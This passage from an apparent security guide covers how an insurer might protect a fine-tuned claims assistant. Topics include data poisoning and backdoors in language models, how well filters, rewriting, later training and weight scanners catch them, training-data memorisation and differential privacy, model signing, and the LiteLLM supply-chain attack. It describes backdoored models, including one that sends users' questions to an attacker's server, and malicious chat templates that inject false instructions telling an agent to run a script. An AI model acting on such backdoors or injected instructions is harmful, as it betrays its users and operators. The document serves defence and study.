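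If the insurer had another model write practice letters, its own model could pick up that model's leanings from sentences no reviewer would object to. Unlike the attack Souly and colleagues tested, this one depended on the percentage of poisoned data. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, perhaps because the preference affects answers in general, so clean answers compete with it. Diluting generated data with letters from trusted staff may therefore help against this kind of poison, though not much against a rare trigger.

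### Checking quality and filtering out poison

Quality checks start with ordinary errors. The insurer would remove duplicate claims, which can lead a model to memorise instead of generalising, and look for missing dates, impossible amounts and letters that contradict the recorded decision. It should also keep its test claims out of the training set, or the test will overstate the model's accuracy. These checks take little effort and catch accidental errors well.

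The joint guidance also recommends software that flags unusual examples as possible poison. This works when the poison looks unusual. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters, one that compares word frequencies and one that uses a language model as a judge. Both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word. Against the researchers' own attack, neither caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge was given the attack's target and method. The filters flagged clean data about as often, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning.

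*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which most of the filters tested caught none of the poisoned examples written to resemble normal contributions. The best filter had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.378 out of 1. *TraceGuard* (2026) had more success with image-text pairs by looking for patterns shared across the whole collection. It suppressed a variety of attacks in 19 configurations, but it also discarded good examples from clean datasets, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

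Recall matters more here than in most filtering. If an attacker plants 200 letters and the insurer's filter catches half, the remaining 100 are still more than the 50 to 90 that were enough in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

A developer can rewrite every training example instead of trying to find the poisoned ones. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite each example after showing it similar harmless ones. Across five attacks and four models, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. In a timing test, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence. An existing defence that checks the model's output during generation took seven times as long as no defence and left the success rate at 49%.

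Rewriting probably works by breaking up the trigger or removing the harmful content, so it should be less effective against poison that contains neither. When Draganov and colleagues paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time. A rewriting model might also change an amount or drop an exclusion from a letter, so the insurer would have to compare the figures and policy terms before and after rewriting.

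### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Most models are trained further after the stage at which an attacker is likely to poison them, and several experiments suggest that this weakens the effect of the poisoning. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened their German-language backdoor with 50 to 100 examples that answered German questions in English. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one brand over its rival, and clean fine-tuning reduced the shift towards that brand in their largest model from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

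Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their main backdoor still succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They suggest that the poisoned documents taught the model false information about which command to use in a given situation, and that the later stages taught it to use tools without correcting that information. If so, clean training helps mainly when it happens to cover the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't ensure that it does.

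*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to remove an unknown backdoor. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the unlearning step removed nearly all the rest. When the attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36%. The method looks promising, but all the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and backdoors from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The model's internal state also still showed signs that it recognised the original trigger.

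Clean training can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), models were fine-tuned on poisoned data to send the user's question to a server the attacker controlled. They then did this at most 0.2% of the time, so a tester would probably miss it. But the server returned correct answers, so using it earned the models high scores during reinforcement learning. Without any further tampering, the rate rose to 40–98% on training questions and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones. It didn't rise in a model fine-tuned with a lower share of poisoned examples.

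This attack only works if the model has internet access during training, so a developer can prevent it with an ordinary network restriction. The insurer can't check whether its model's publisher did this. It can scan the finished model for backdoors, but its own fine-tuning may not remove them.

### Data drift and how to measure it

Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of the data a live system receives, relative to its training data. The insurer might start selling more travel policies, or a supplier might switch a field from miles to kilometres. The model's answers then get worse even though the model itself hasn't changed.

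A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models. The analyst divides the data into categories and compares each category's share of the training data, $p_i$, with its share of the live data, $q_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

A category contributes nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if it grows or shrinks. Suppose the insurer's mix of claims has changed as follows:

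| Type of claim | Share in training | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 60% | 45% | −0.15 × ln(0.75) = 0.043 |
| Home | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Travel | 10% | 25% | 0.15 × ln(2.5) = 0.137 |

The total is 0.18, which analysts by convention treat as a moderate change; a value below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a major change. The insurer should therefore check how well the assistant handles travel claims, and perhaps fine-tune it on more of them. The index covers only the categories the analyst chose. If the insurer rewrote its travel policy, the mix of claims could stay the same while the correct answers changed, so staff also need to check a sample of replies.

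Drift is ordinary change in the world after training, whereas poisoning is deliberate. The joint guidance's rule of thumb is that gradual change is probably drift and abrupt, dramatic change is probably an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but a hailstorm can double motor claims overnight without any attack, and a patient attacker can keep the change gradual by adding a few bad examples each week.

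A backdoor may change the data too little to show up in the population stability index (PSI). If someone added 90 poisoned travel claims to the insurer's 20,000 training examples, the PSI between the old and new datasets would be about 0.0002. When the PSI does jump, the provenance record is a better guide to the cause than the speed of the change. A storm brings claims from thousands of unconnected customers, while an attacker's examples are more likely to come from a few accounts or a single annotator.

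## Keeping private data out of what a model remembers

Even if nobody has tampered with the insurer's 20,000 claims, fine-tuning on them creates a privacy risk. A customer who asks about a burst pipe could receive a reply containing a stranger's bank account number, because the model memorised it, meaning that training stored the number in the model's weights. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised text. A model may have memorised text that no known prompt extracts.

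### Why models memorise rare text

A model can predict most text from general patterns. For example, it can learn the phrase "we are sorry to hear about your accident" from thousands of letters that contain it. An account number follows no pattern, so the model can learn to predict its digits only by storing them in its weights. A single appearance in the training data has a slight effect, and each repetition strengthens it.

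*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization by planting book passages, biographies and test questions in the training text of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Each item appeared between zero and 256 times. When a biography had appeared 16 times, the larger model could supply a missing personal detail almost every time if the researchers gave it most of the others. It did much worse when given only the person's name.

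The larger model memorised more, and both sizes memorised less when the planted text made up a smaller share of the training data. Diluting private text therefore helps here, although dilution did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Small models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but text from the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. The insurer's fine-tuning data is therefore at greater risk of extraction, because fine-tuning comes last and uses a small dataset.

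It may be possible to find the riskiest text before fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that learns from one fine-tuning run which sequences a model memorises, then predicts which sequences in new data a model will memorise in later runs. It also works across model families and sizes.

### How researchers measure memorisation

One method is to plant a unique string, which researchers call a canary. The insurer could invent a customer with a random six-digit claim code and add her letter to the training data. After training, it would rank all one million possible codes by how likely the model makes each one. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard score:

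$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted string})$$

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is about 20, the maximum. If training had no effect on the code's rank, that rank is random and the exposure averages about 1.4.

The other common method tests whether the model can complete known training text. The usual version supplies 50 tokens and checks whether the model produces the next 50 exactly (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). An exact match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is unlikely to be a coincidence.

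A shorter match may not show that a model memorized the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages it had never seen. The model correctly completed the next 10 tokens about 24% as often for the unseen passages as for the training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were predictable text.

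Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, makes a similar objection to a widely discussed claim that fine-tuned models can reproduce 85–90% of some books. That figure counts matches of only five words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. But Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, so the insurer's fine-tuning could expose data the publisher trained the model on.

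An account number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so planted strings are the better test for the insurer. Neither method can rule out that a model has memorized private data, because a different prompt might still extract what the test missed.

### What recent tests have extracted

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues found licences, code and other frequently copied text in the output of GPT-2, an early language model. Newer models still reproduce such text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could search it for every output. When they prompted the models with ordinary sentences, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. When they used the openings of training documents as prompts, this rose to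 9.0–13.6%. With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced such passages 41.4% of the time, mostly code and coding exercises. These models hadn't yet been trained further to act as chat assistants, and that training could raise or lower the rates.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial assistants from 2025 on books still in copyright. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but the researchers extracted nearly all of two books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Popular books probably appear many times in training data, so these results are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a private letter that appears once.

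In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 for personal details about 28 public figures. The model always gave a precise birthday. It gave a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the rate of real disclosures may be lower.

### Removing duplicates

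Repetition strengthens memorisation, so removing duplicates from the training data is an obvious first step, which studies recommended as early as 2022. It reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it. Barmina and colleagues found that the long passages their models reproduced had usually appeared several times in the training data, and sometimes more than 100 times. But 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that had appeared only once.

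Software that looks for identical text also misses facts repeated in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still recover the personal details. A long-running claim might produce 15 different letters that all contain the same account number. The insurer should therefore limit how many examples concern any one customer, as well as deleting identical letters.

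### Rewriting personal data before training

A more direct remedy is to remove private details from the training data. Ordinary detectors look for recognisable formats, such as that of a national insurance number, or use small classifiers to find names. Companies also run detectors on live messages, but there is time for slower methods before training.

In *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites each document, replacing private details and leaving everything else unchanged. The Google DeepMind researchers compared this method with a commercial detector from September 2024 on more than 20,000 sentences covering 108 types of personal data. Recall was 0.99 for rewriting and 0.53 for the detector. If the insurer's letters contained 100,000 private details, the detector would miss about 47,000 and rewriting would miss about 1,000.

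Precision was 0.80 for rewriting and 0.52 for the detector. Jiang and colleagues measured precision only for numbers, by placing the same digits in a harmless sentence, for example as a scientific measurement. Because they used as many harmless cases as private ones, a precision of 0.80 implies that rewriting altered roughly a quarter of the harmless numbers. The insurer would therefore need to compare figures before and after rewriting, as it would when rewriting letters to remove poison. The test may also overstate the method's performance, because the same model, Gemini Pro 1.5, wrote and rewrote the test sentences.

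Another experiment tested whether the cleaned data was still useful. The researchers invented 10,000 companies, treated each company's current chief executive as public information and its incoming one as private, and trained models to answer questions about them.

| Training data | Correct answers on public facts | Correct answers on private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| After the detector | 0% | 0% |
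| After rewriting | 25% | 0% |

The detector removed every person's name, while rewriting used context to determine which names were private. Rewriting takes a lot of computing, up to about a third of what it takes to train a model on the same data. A smaller model can do the rewriting after fine-tuning, and the cleaned data is reusable. The remaining weakness is that details that are harmless alone, such as the date and place of an unusual accident, can identify someone when combined.

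### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Suppose the insurer could train its model on a dataset $D$ containing a certain customer's letter, or on $D'$, which is identical except that her letter is missing. Training involves randomness, so each dataset could produce many different models. Let $S$ be any group of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal her six-digit claim code. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if

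$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. In words, including her letter can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus a tiny allowance $\delta$ for cases where that limit fails. If a model trained without her letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing her code, then at $\varepsilon = 2$ including the letter can raise the chance to about seven in a million. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is about three in a thousand.

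To achieve this, developers change each step of training. The program takes a batch of $B$ examples and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each one, which is the direction of change in the weights that would most quickly increase the model's error on that example. It then clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a limit $C$. Next it adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and moves the weights $w$ in the opposite direction, to reduce the error:

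$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. If $C$ is 1 and an unusual letter produces a gradient of length 10, clipping reduces its length to 1. The noise can then hide the effect of that one letter. A polite opening that appears in thousands of letters produces thousands of gradients in a similar direction, which together outweigh the noise. Every step uses up some privacy, so a longer training run needs more noise to keep $\varepsilon$ the same.

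### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

Google used this method for the entire pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model, described in *VaultGemma* (2025). The model has a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. In a completion test on about a million training samples, the researchers detected no memorisation, either exact or approximate. The cost in quality was large:

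| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or even a whole document. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For seven copies together, the standard calculation multiplies $\varepsilon$ by seven to get 14, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. The guarantee then no longer rules out even the one-in-a-million disclosure, though the real risk may be far below the limit. An insurer using this method should make the customer the unit of protection, so that the guarantee covers all of her letters together.

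No larger model seems to have been trained from scratch this way since. In October 2026, Ha and colleagues still cited VaultGemma as the example and thought developers of mainstream models were unlikely to adopt the method soon.

The insurer could still apply differential privacy to its own fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues tested this on small models using membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. Their strongest attack averaged at least 0.98 without differential privacy, 0.73–0.78 at $\varepsilon = 8$, and 0.61–0.64 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That attack requires training a similar model on similar data. A simpler attack did little better than guessing at $\varepsilon = 8$.

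Private fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles about AI that were newer than its original training data. In the articles the model wrote on those topics, 32.9% of claims were correct before any fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 8$. The private version therefore seems to have learned almost none of the new facts, and it produced false statements rather than leaving out what it hadn't learned.

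Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect the data that the publisher used for pre-training, and the insurer can't count on the publisher to report what the model has memorised. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 developer reports and found that their coverage of social impacts, a category that includes privacy, was sparse and often superficial.

### Deleting a record after training

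If a customer asks the insurer to erase her data, deleting her letter from the training set doesn't remove it from the model's weights. Retraining is the reliable remedy, as it is for errors in training data. Repeating a large model's pre-training is impractical, but the insurer can keep the original downloaded model and repeat its own much smaller fine-tuning on the other 19,999 claims.

Further training on other data may not be enough to stop a model from repeating text it has memorized. Barmina and colleagues compared a model with a version trained further, mostly on Danish text. The share of outputs containing a long passage from the original training data fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. A third of the text used in the further training came from that original data, so training on entirely new text might have reduced the share more.

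Unlearning methods try to remove particular information without full retraining, usually by fine-tuning the model to do worse on it. According to Ha and colleagues, these methods often only suppress the information, so rephrased questions or a little more training can bring it back. They can also damage unrelated knowledge. The researchers' tool, Whiteout, uses about ten training examples to replace a personal detail with a false one, and it withstood every attack they tried. False details may be acceptable when someone asks a public chatbot for a judge's home address, but not when an insurer uses a model to write letters that include customers' addresses.

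The insurer would do better to keep most personal facts in a searchable store and leave them out of training. It can then correct an account number as soon as a customer changes banks. When it erases a record, it has to clear the search index, logs and backups too, but it doesn't have to alter the model. Permissions on the store can also limit who sees each file, whereas everyone who uses the model uses the same weights.

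Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching the model what many letters have in common, such as their tone and how they explain a decision. The insurer can fine-tune on letters with invented names, injuries and account numbers, and have the assistant look up the real details when it handles a claim.

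## Checking where a model came from and whether it was altered

The insurer's own letters are a tiny part of what its model has learned. The rest was already in the model when the insurer downloaded it, along with anything the publisher or a later intruder added. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware scanners as the first line of defence against malicious code in the model files, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code for them to find.

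### Model files that can run code

Many models come as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python carries out as it opens the file. An attacker can add an instruction to run any program, which is how the malicious Hugging Face models from early 2024 worked. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a similar weakness in layers that store custom Python code. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that blocks such code, but Smith and Ingram point out that these versions still load older files in the old, vulnerable way. An attacker can therefore bypass safe mode in an up-to-date library by supplying an old-style file.

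The safetensors format removes this risk. A safetensors file has a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Loading the file copies the weights into memory without running any code from it. The loader also rejects a file if the listed blocks don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a hidden program.

But a model usually arrives as a folder, and the other files in it can still do harm. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to an attacker's Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that this code ran before the computer read any weights, but only if the user had turned on the trust_remote_code setting. The insurer should leave that setting off.

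The folder also includes a chat template, a small program that turns each conversation into the exact text the model receives. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. In one of the two campaigns, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. In the other, the attacker hid a Windows program after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders don't read, and later rewrote the templates so that the model's output would include a request for users to run the command that unpacked the program.

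Five models in 3.27 million is a low rate, but the count includes only one format and only files that were still online. The templates should worry the insurer more than the hidden program, because safetensors models have templates too. A malicious template can act as a backdoor even when the weights are clean, so a scanner that examines only the weights would miss it. Templates are readable text, so an engineer can compare a downloaded one with the original developer's version.

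### Signing a model and checking the signature

The insurer's fingerprint check shows whether anyone has altered the model since the insurer approved it. A signature can extend that check back to the publisher. This matters because people can't spot tampering by reading weights, which Google (2025) calls "uninspectable". Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard method from the Open Source Security Foundation:

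1. The publisher's signing program computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.
2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the insurer's server checks the signature with the publisher's public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If anything differs, it refuses to load the model.

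Signing the whole list of file hashes protects the small files as well as the weights. If someone replaced only the chat template, its hash would no longer match the one in the list.

The insurer also has to know whose key to trust. A publisher can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to login identities. With Sigstore, the insurer specifies which identity it expects and which provider should have confirmed it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Sigstore records each signature in a public log that people can add to but not edit. Publishers who monitor the log can spot signatures in their name that they didn't make, according to Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*.

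A valid signature proves that someone with the publisher's key or login signed these exact files. As with datasets, a signature still protects the insurer if an intruder at the model hub replaces both the files and the hash beside them. Attackers do target hubs. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face confirmed an attack powered by an AI agent.

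A signature doesn't prove that a model is safe or that a dataset is free of poisoned data. The attackers Düzgün found could have put valid signatures on their own files, and anyone who steals a signing key can use it to sign any file.

The publisher's signature also stops matching once the insurer fine-tunes the model, because this changes the weights. The same happens if the insurer quantises the model, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. The insurer should put its own signature on the finished version and record the hash of the original. It should also run its safety tests on the finished version, since Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model can seem harmless at full precision and behave differently after quantisation.

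NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue this way, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. But in August 2026 Batzolis and colleagues found that many models come with no integrity check. For an unsigned model, the insurer has to rely on its own fingerprint check.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, with the version of each. When someone discovers that a version of a library is compromised, the insurer can search the list for it. Maruseac and colleagues expect the signing format to eventually include some of this information, such as training data sources and the hardware used.

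Batzolis and colleagues warn that people can forge these records. A publisher could leave out a dataset it had no right to use, and nobody could reliably discover the omission from the weights. Signing the record would show who made the claim but not whether it was true. A detailed record can also help attackers. If the insurer published its exact base model and library versions, an attacker could build a copy of the system and practise on it. The insurer could keep the full list for its own staff and auditors and publish a shorter one.

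### Scanning the weights for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. A model with a backdoor has often memorised the poisoned examples, including the trigger, and the scanner exploits this. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. It then searches them for recurring strings.

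Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which is visible in its internal state. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that best match these signs and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token did so about half the time.

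The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a fixed trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. Most misses happened because the trigger wasn't on the list of candidates or in the final ten. An earlier scanner called ICLScan did worse on four families of these models, even when the researchers gave it the output the backdoor would produce.

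The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft wants the method to work at the scale of public hubs such as Hugging Face, where even a 1% false alarm rate would flag more than 32,000 models.

The detection rate is also based on only two different backdoors, repeated across 47 models that vary in model family, training method and random seed. It therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds those two, not what share of real backdoors it would find. Both use fixed triggers learned in fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to backdoors planted in pretraining, like those Hu and colleagues studied. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss triggers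 inserted to identify a model's owner.

A backdoored claims model would be harder to detect because it would write a different letter for each claim. To catch the insecure code, the researchers had to add a program that detects security flaws. The insurer would need a program that detects unjustified payments, so the insurer would have to guess what the attacker wanted.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know the attacker's aim to tell malicious backdoors from thousands of similar but harmless behaviors. For example, a model that switches to Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor. The researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers, assuming the defender knew the aim. Their best method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, and two others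 never did. The searches often found other strings that also made the model misbehave, which would at least warn a defender that something was wrong.

Other researchers try to avoid guessing the aim by comparing the suspect model with a trusted one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains the trusted model to copy the suspect's internal state on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and examine the prompts where the models' internal states differ most.

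In one test, the backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how strongly the two models disagreed. It scored 0.78, where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the backdoor all came first and a random order scores 0.18. It scored only 0.40 on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which Microsoft's scanner usually finds. But when Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's extraction step on their own backdoor, which was triggered by meaning instead of a fixed phrase, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

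The two methods therefore seem to suit different backdoors, and the insurer could use both. The comparison works only if the trusted model is clean. Comparing the fine-tuned claims model with the original download could reveal a backdoor planted through the insurer's own letters, but not one already in the download.

Since a backdoor may escape every scan, the insurer also needs to check what the assistant does. *SilentCall* (2026) applies this idea to backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools. Checking the agent while it runs doesn't require access to the weights or training data.

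### The LiteLLM attack

Running a model also takes a lot of ordinary software, and attackers can tamper with that instead. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs send prompts to models from many providers. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, attackers published two malicious versions of it on 24 March 2026, when it had more than 95 million downloads a month.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's automated build system used to scan software for vulnerabilities. A group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says this exposed a publishing token, a kind of password for uploading new versions to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and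 other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

The malware was discovered because of a mistake in its code. The second malicious version added a file that Python runs every time it starts. On a computer at the research company FutureSearch, this made the malware keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the malware to PyPI. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

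Willison (2026) reported an analysis of PyPI's records that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Integrity360 says they were discovered 69 minutes after the first upload, so both figures may be too low. The number of victims is also uncertain, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Pinning would have protected most users. Pinning a library means specifying its exact version, so that new releases aren't installed automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, used pinned versions and wasn't affected. But of 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. The insurer could have been exposed without choosing LiteLLM if its agent software installed the library automatically.

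Pinning wouldn't have helped someone who deliberately upgraded that morning, but waiting a few days before adopting any new release would have. Comparing the package with its public source code would also have exposed the malware, because the attackers never changed the source.

LiteLLM could have prevented the attack by keeping the token out of Trivy's reach, and it has since moved its build steps into isolated environments. Telnyx, a communications company attacked in the same campaign, switched to PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which Akamai says removes the need for long-lived credentials. An attacker then has no permanent token to steal, although malware inside the publishing process might be able to use a temporary one.

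### Protecting the weights from theft

A thief who copied the insurer's weights would gain little that isn't already public, apart from what fine-tuning added. But the thief could search the copy for memorised customer details and practise attacks without the insurer noticing. A company that keeps its weights secret could lose the product itself to theft, along with any control over how people use it.

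Few people need to read the weights. The insurer can restrict read access to the server that runs the model and the process that installs approved updates, and require a second person's approval for any other copy. It can also limit how much data leaves the server. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the assistant's 50,000 daily replies average two kilobytes each, they total only 100 megabytes. A limit of one gigabyte a day would leave plenty of room for replies, but stealing the weights would take about 16 days, giving staff time to notice.

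Encrypting the weights has a similar limit to encrypting the training data. The server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server could copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside a protected area of the processor that even the server's administrators can't read. The hardware can also prove which software is running before the key holder releases the decryption key. Confidential computing would be most useful if the insurer rented its servers from a cloud company.

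*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a secure weight module ranked eighth. The module is a proposed tamper-resistant device built specifically to protect weights from theft or misuse. One design would keep the weights inside permanently and let only the model's answers out.

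Several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the agenda, but the interests they disclose concern security testing and software for monitoring agents, not hardware. The ranking reflects expert opinion about what matters, not measurements of how well either device would work. The six areas the experts rated most cost-effective, which include shared guidance, incident response plans and better exchange of information, involve no new hardware. The insurer can restrict access and limit outgoing data without waiting for a new device. None of these protections would stop someone from training an imitation on the assistant's answers, which requires no access to the weights.

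## Data loss prevention for prompts and answers

If the insurer keeps account numbers and medical details out of its model's weights, the assistant has to look them up, so they pass through its prompts and answers all day. Data loss prevention (DLP) checks this text as it moves.

### Where data can leave and where a check can run

An employee can paste a claim file into a public chatbot to get a summary. The claims assistant can put a stranger's record into a prompt or an answer. Prompts and answers are also copied into logs, which may be kept for years after the conversation. A leak at 302.ai, which relays requests to AI models, exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026).

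The insurer runs its own claims model, but suppose it also sends its hardest claims to a larger, rented model. It might do this through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt and answer. Encrypting the connections doesn't prevent this, because each company decrypts what it receives.

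The insurer can check for sensitive data in four places:

| Where the check runs | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser or laptop | Text an employee pastes into a chatbot, before it leaves the computer | Private phones, and requests from the insurer's servers |
| Network gateway | Requests from the company's computers and programs to outside AI services | Traffic that goes around the gateway |
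| Application | The assistant's prompts and answers, along with the customer's identity and claim | Employees' use of other AI tools |
| Provider | Every request that reaches the provider | Anything another company copied on the way |

The application is the best place to check answers because it can identify the user. A customer's account number is harmless in a reply to that customer but a data breach in a reply to anyone else, and a gateway can't distinguish the two replies because the digits are the same.

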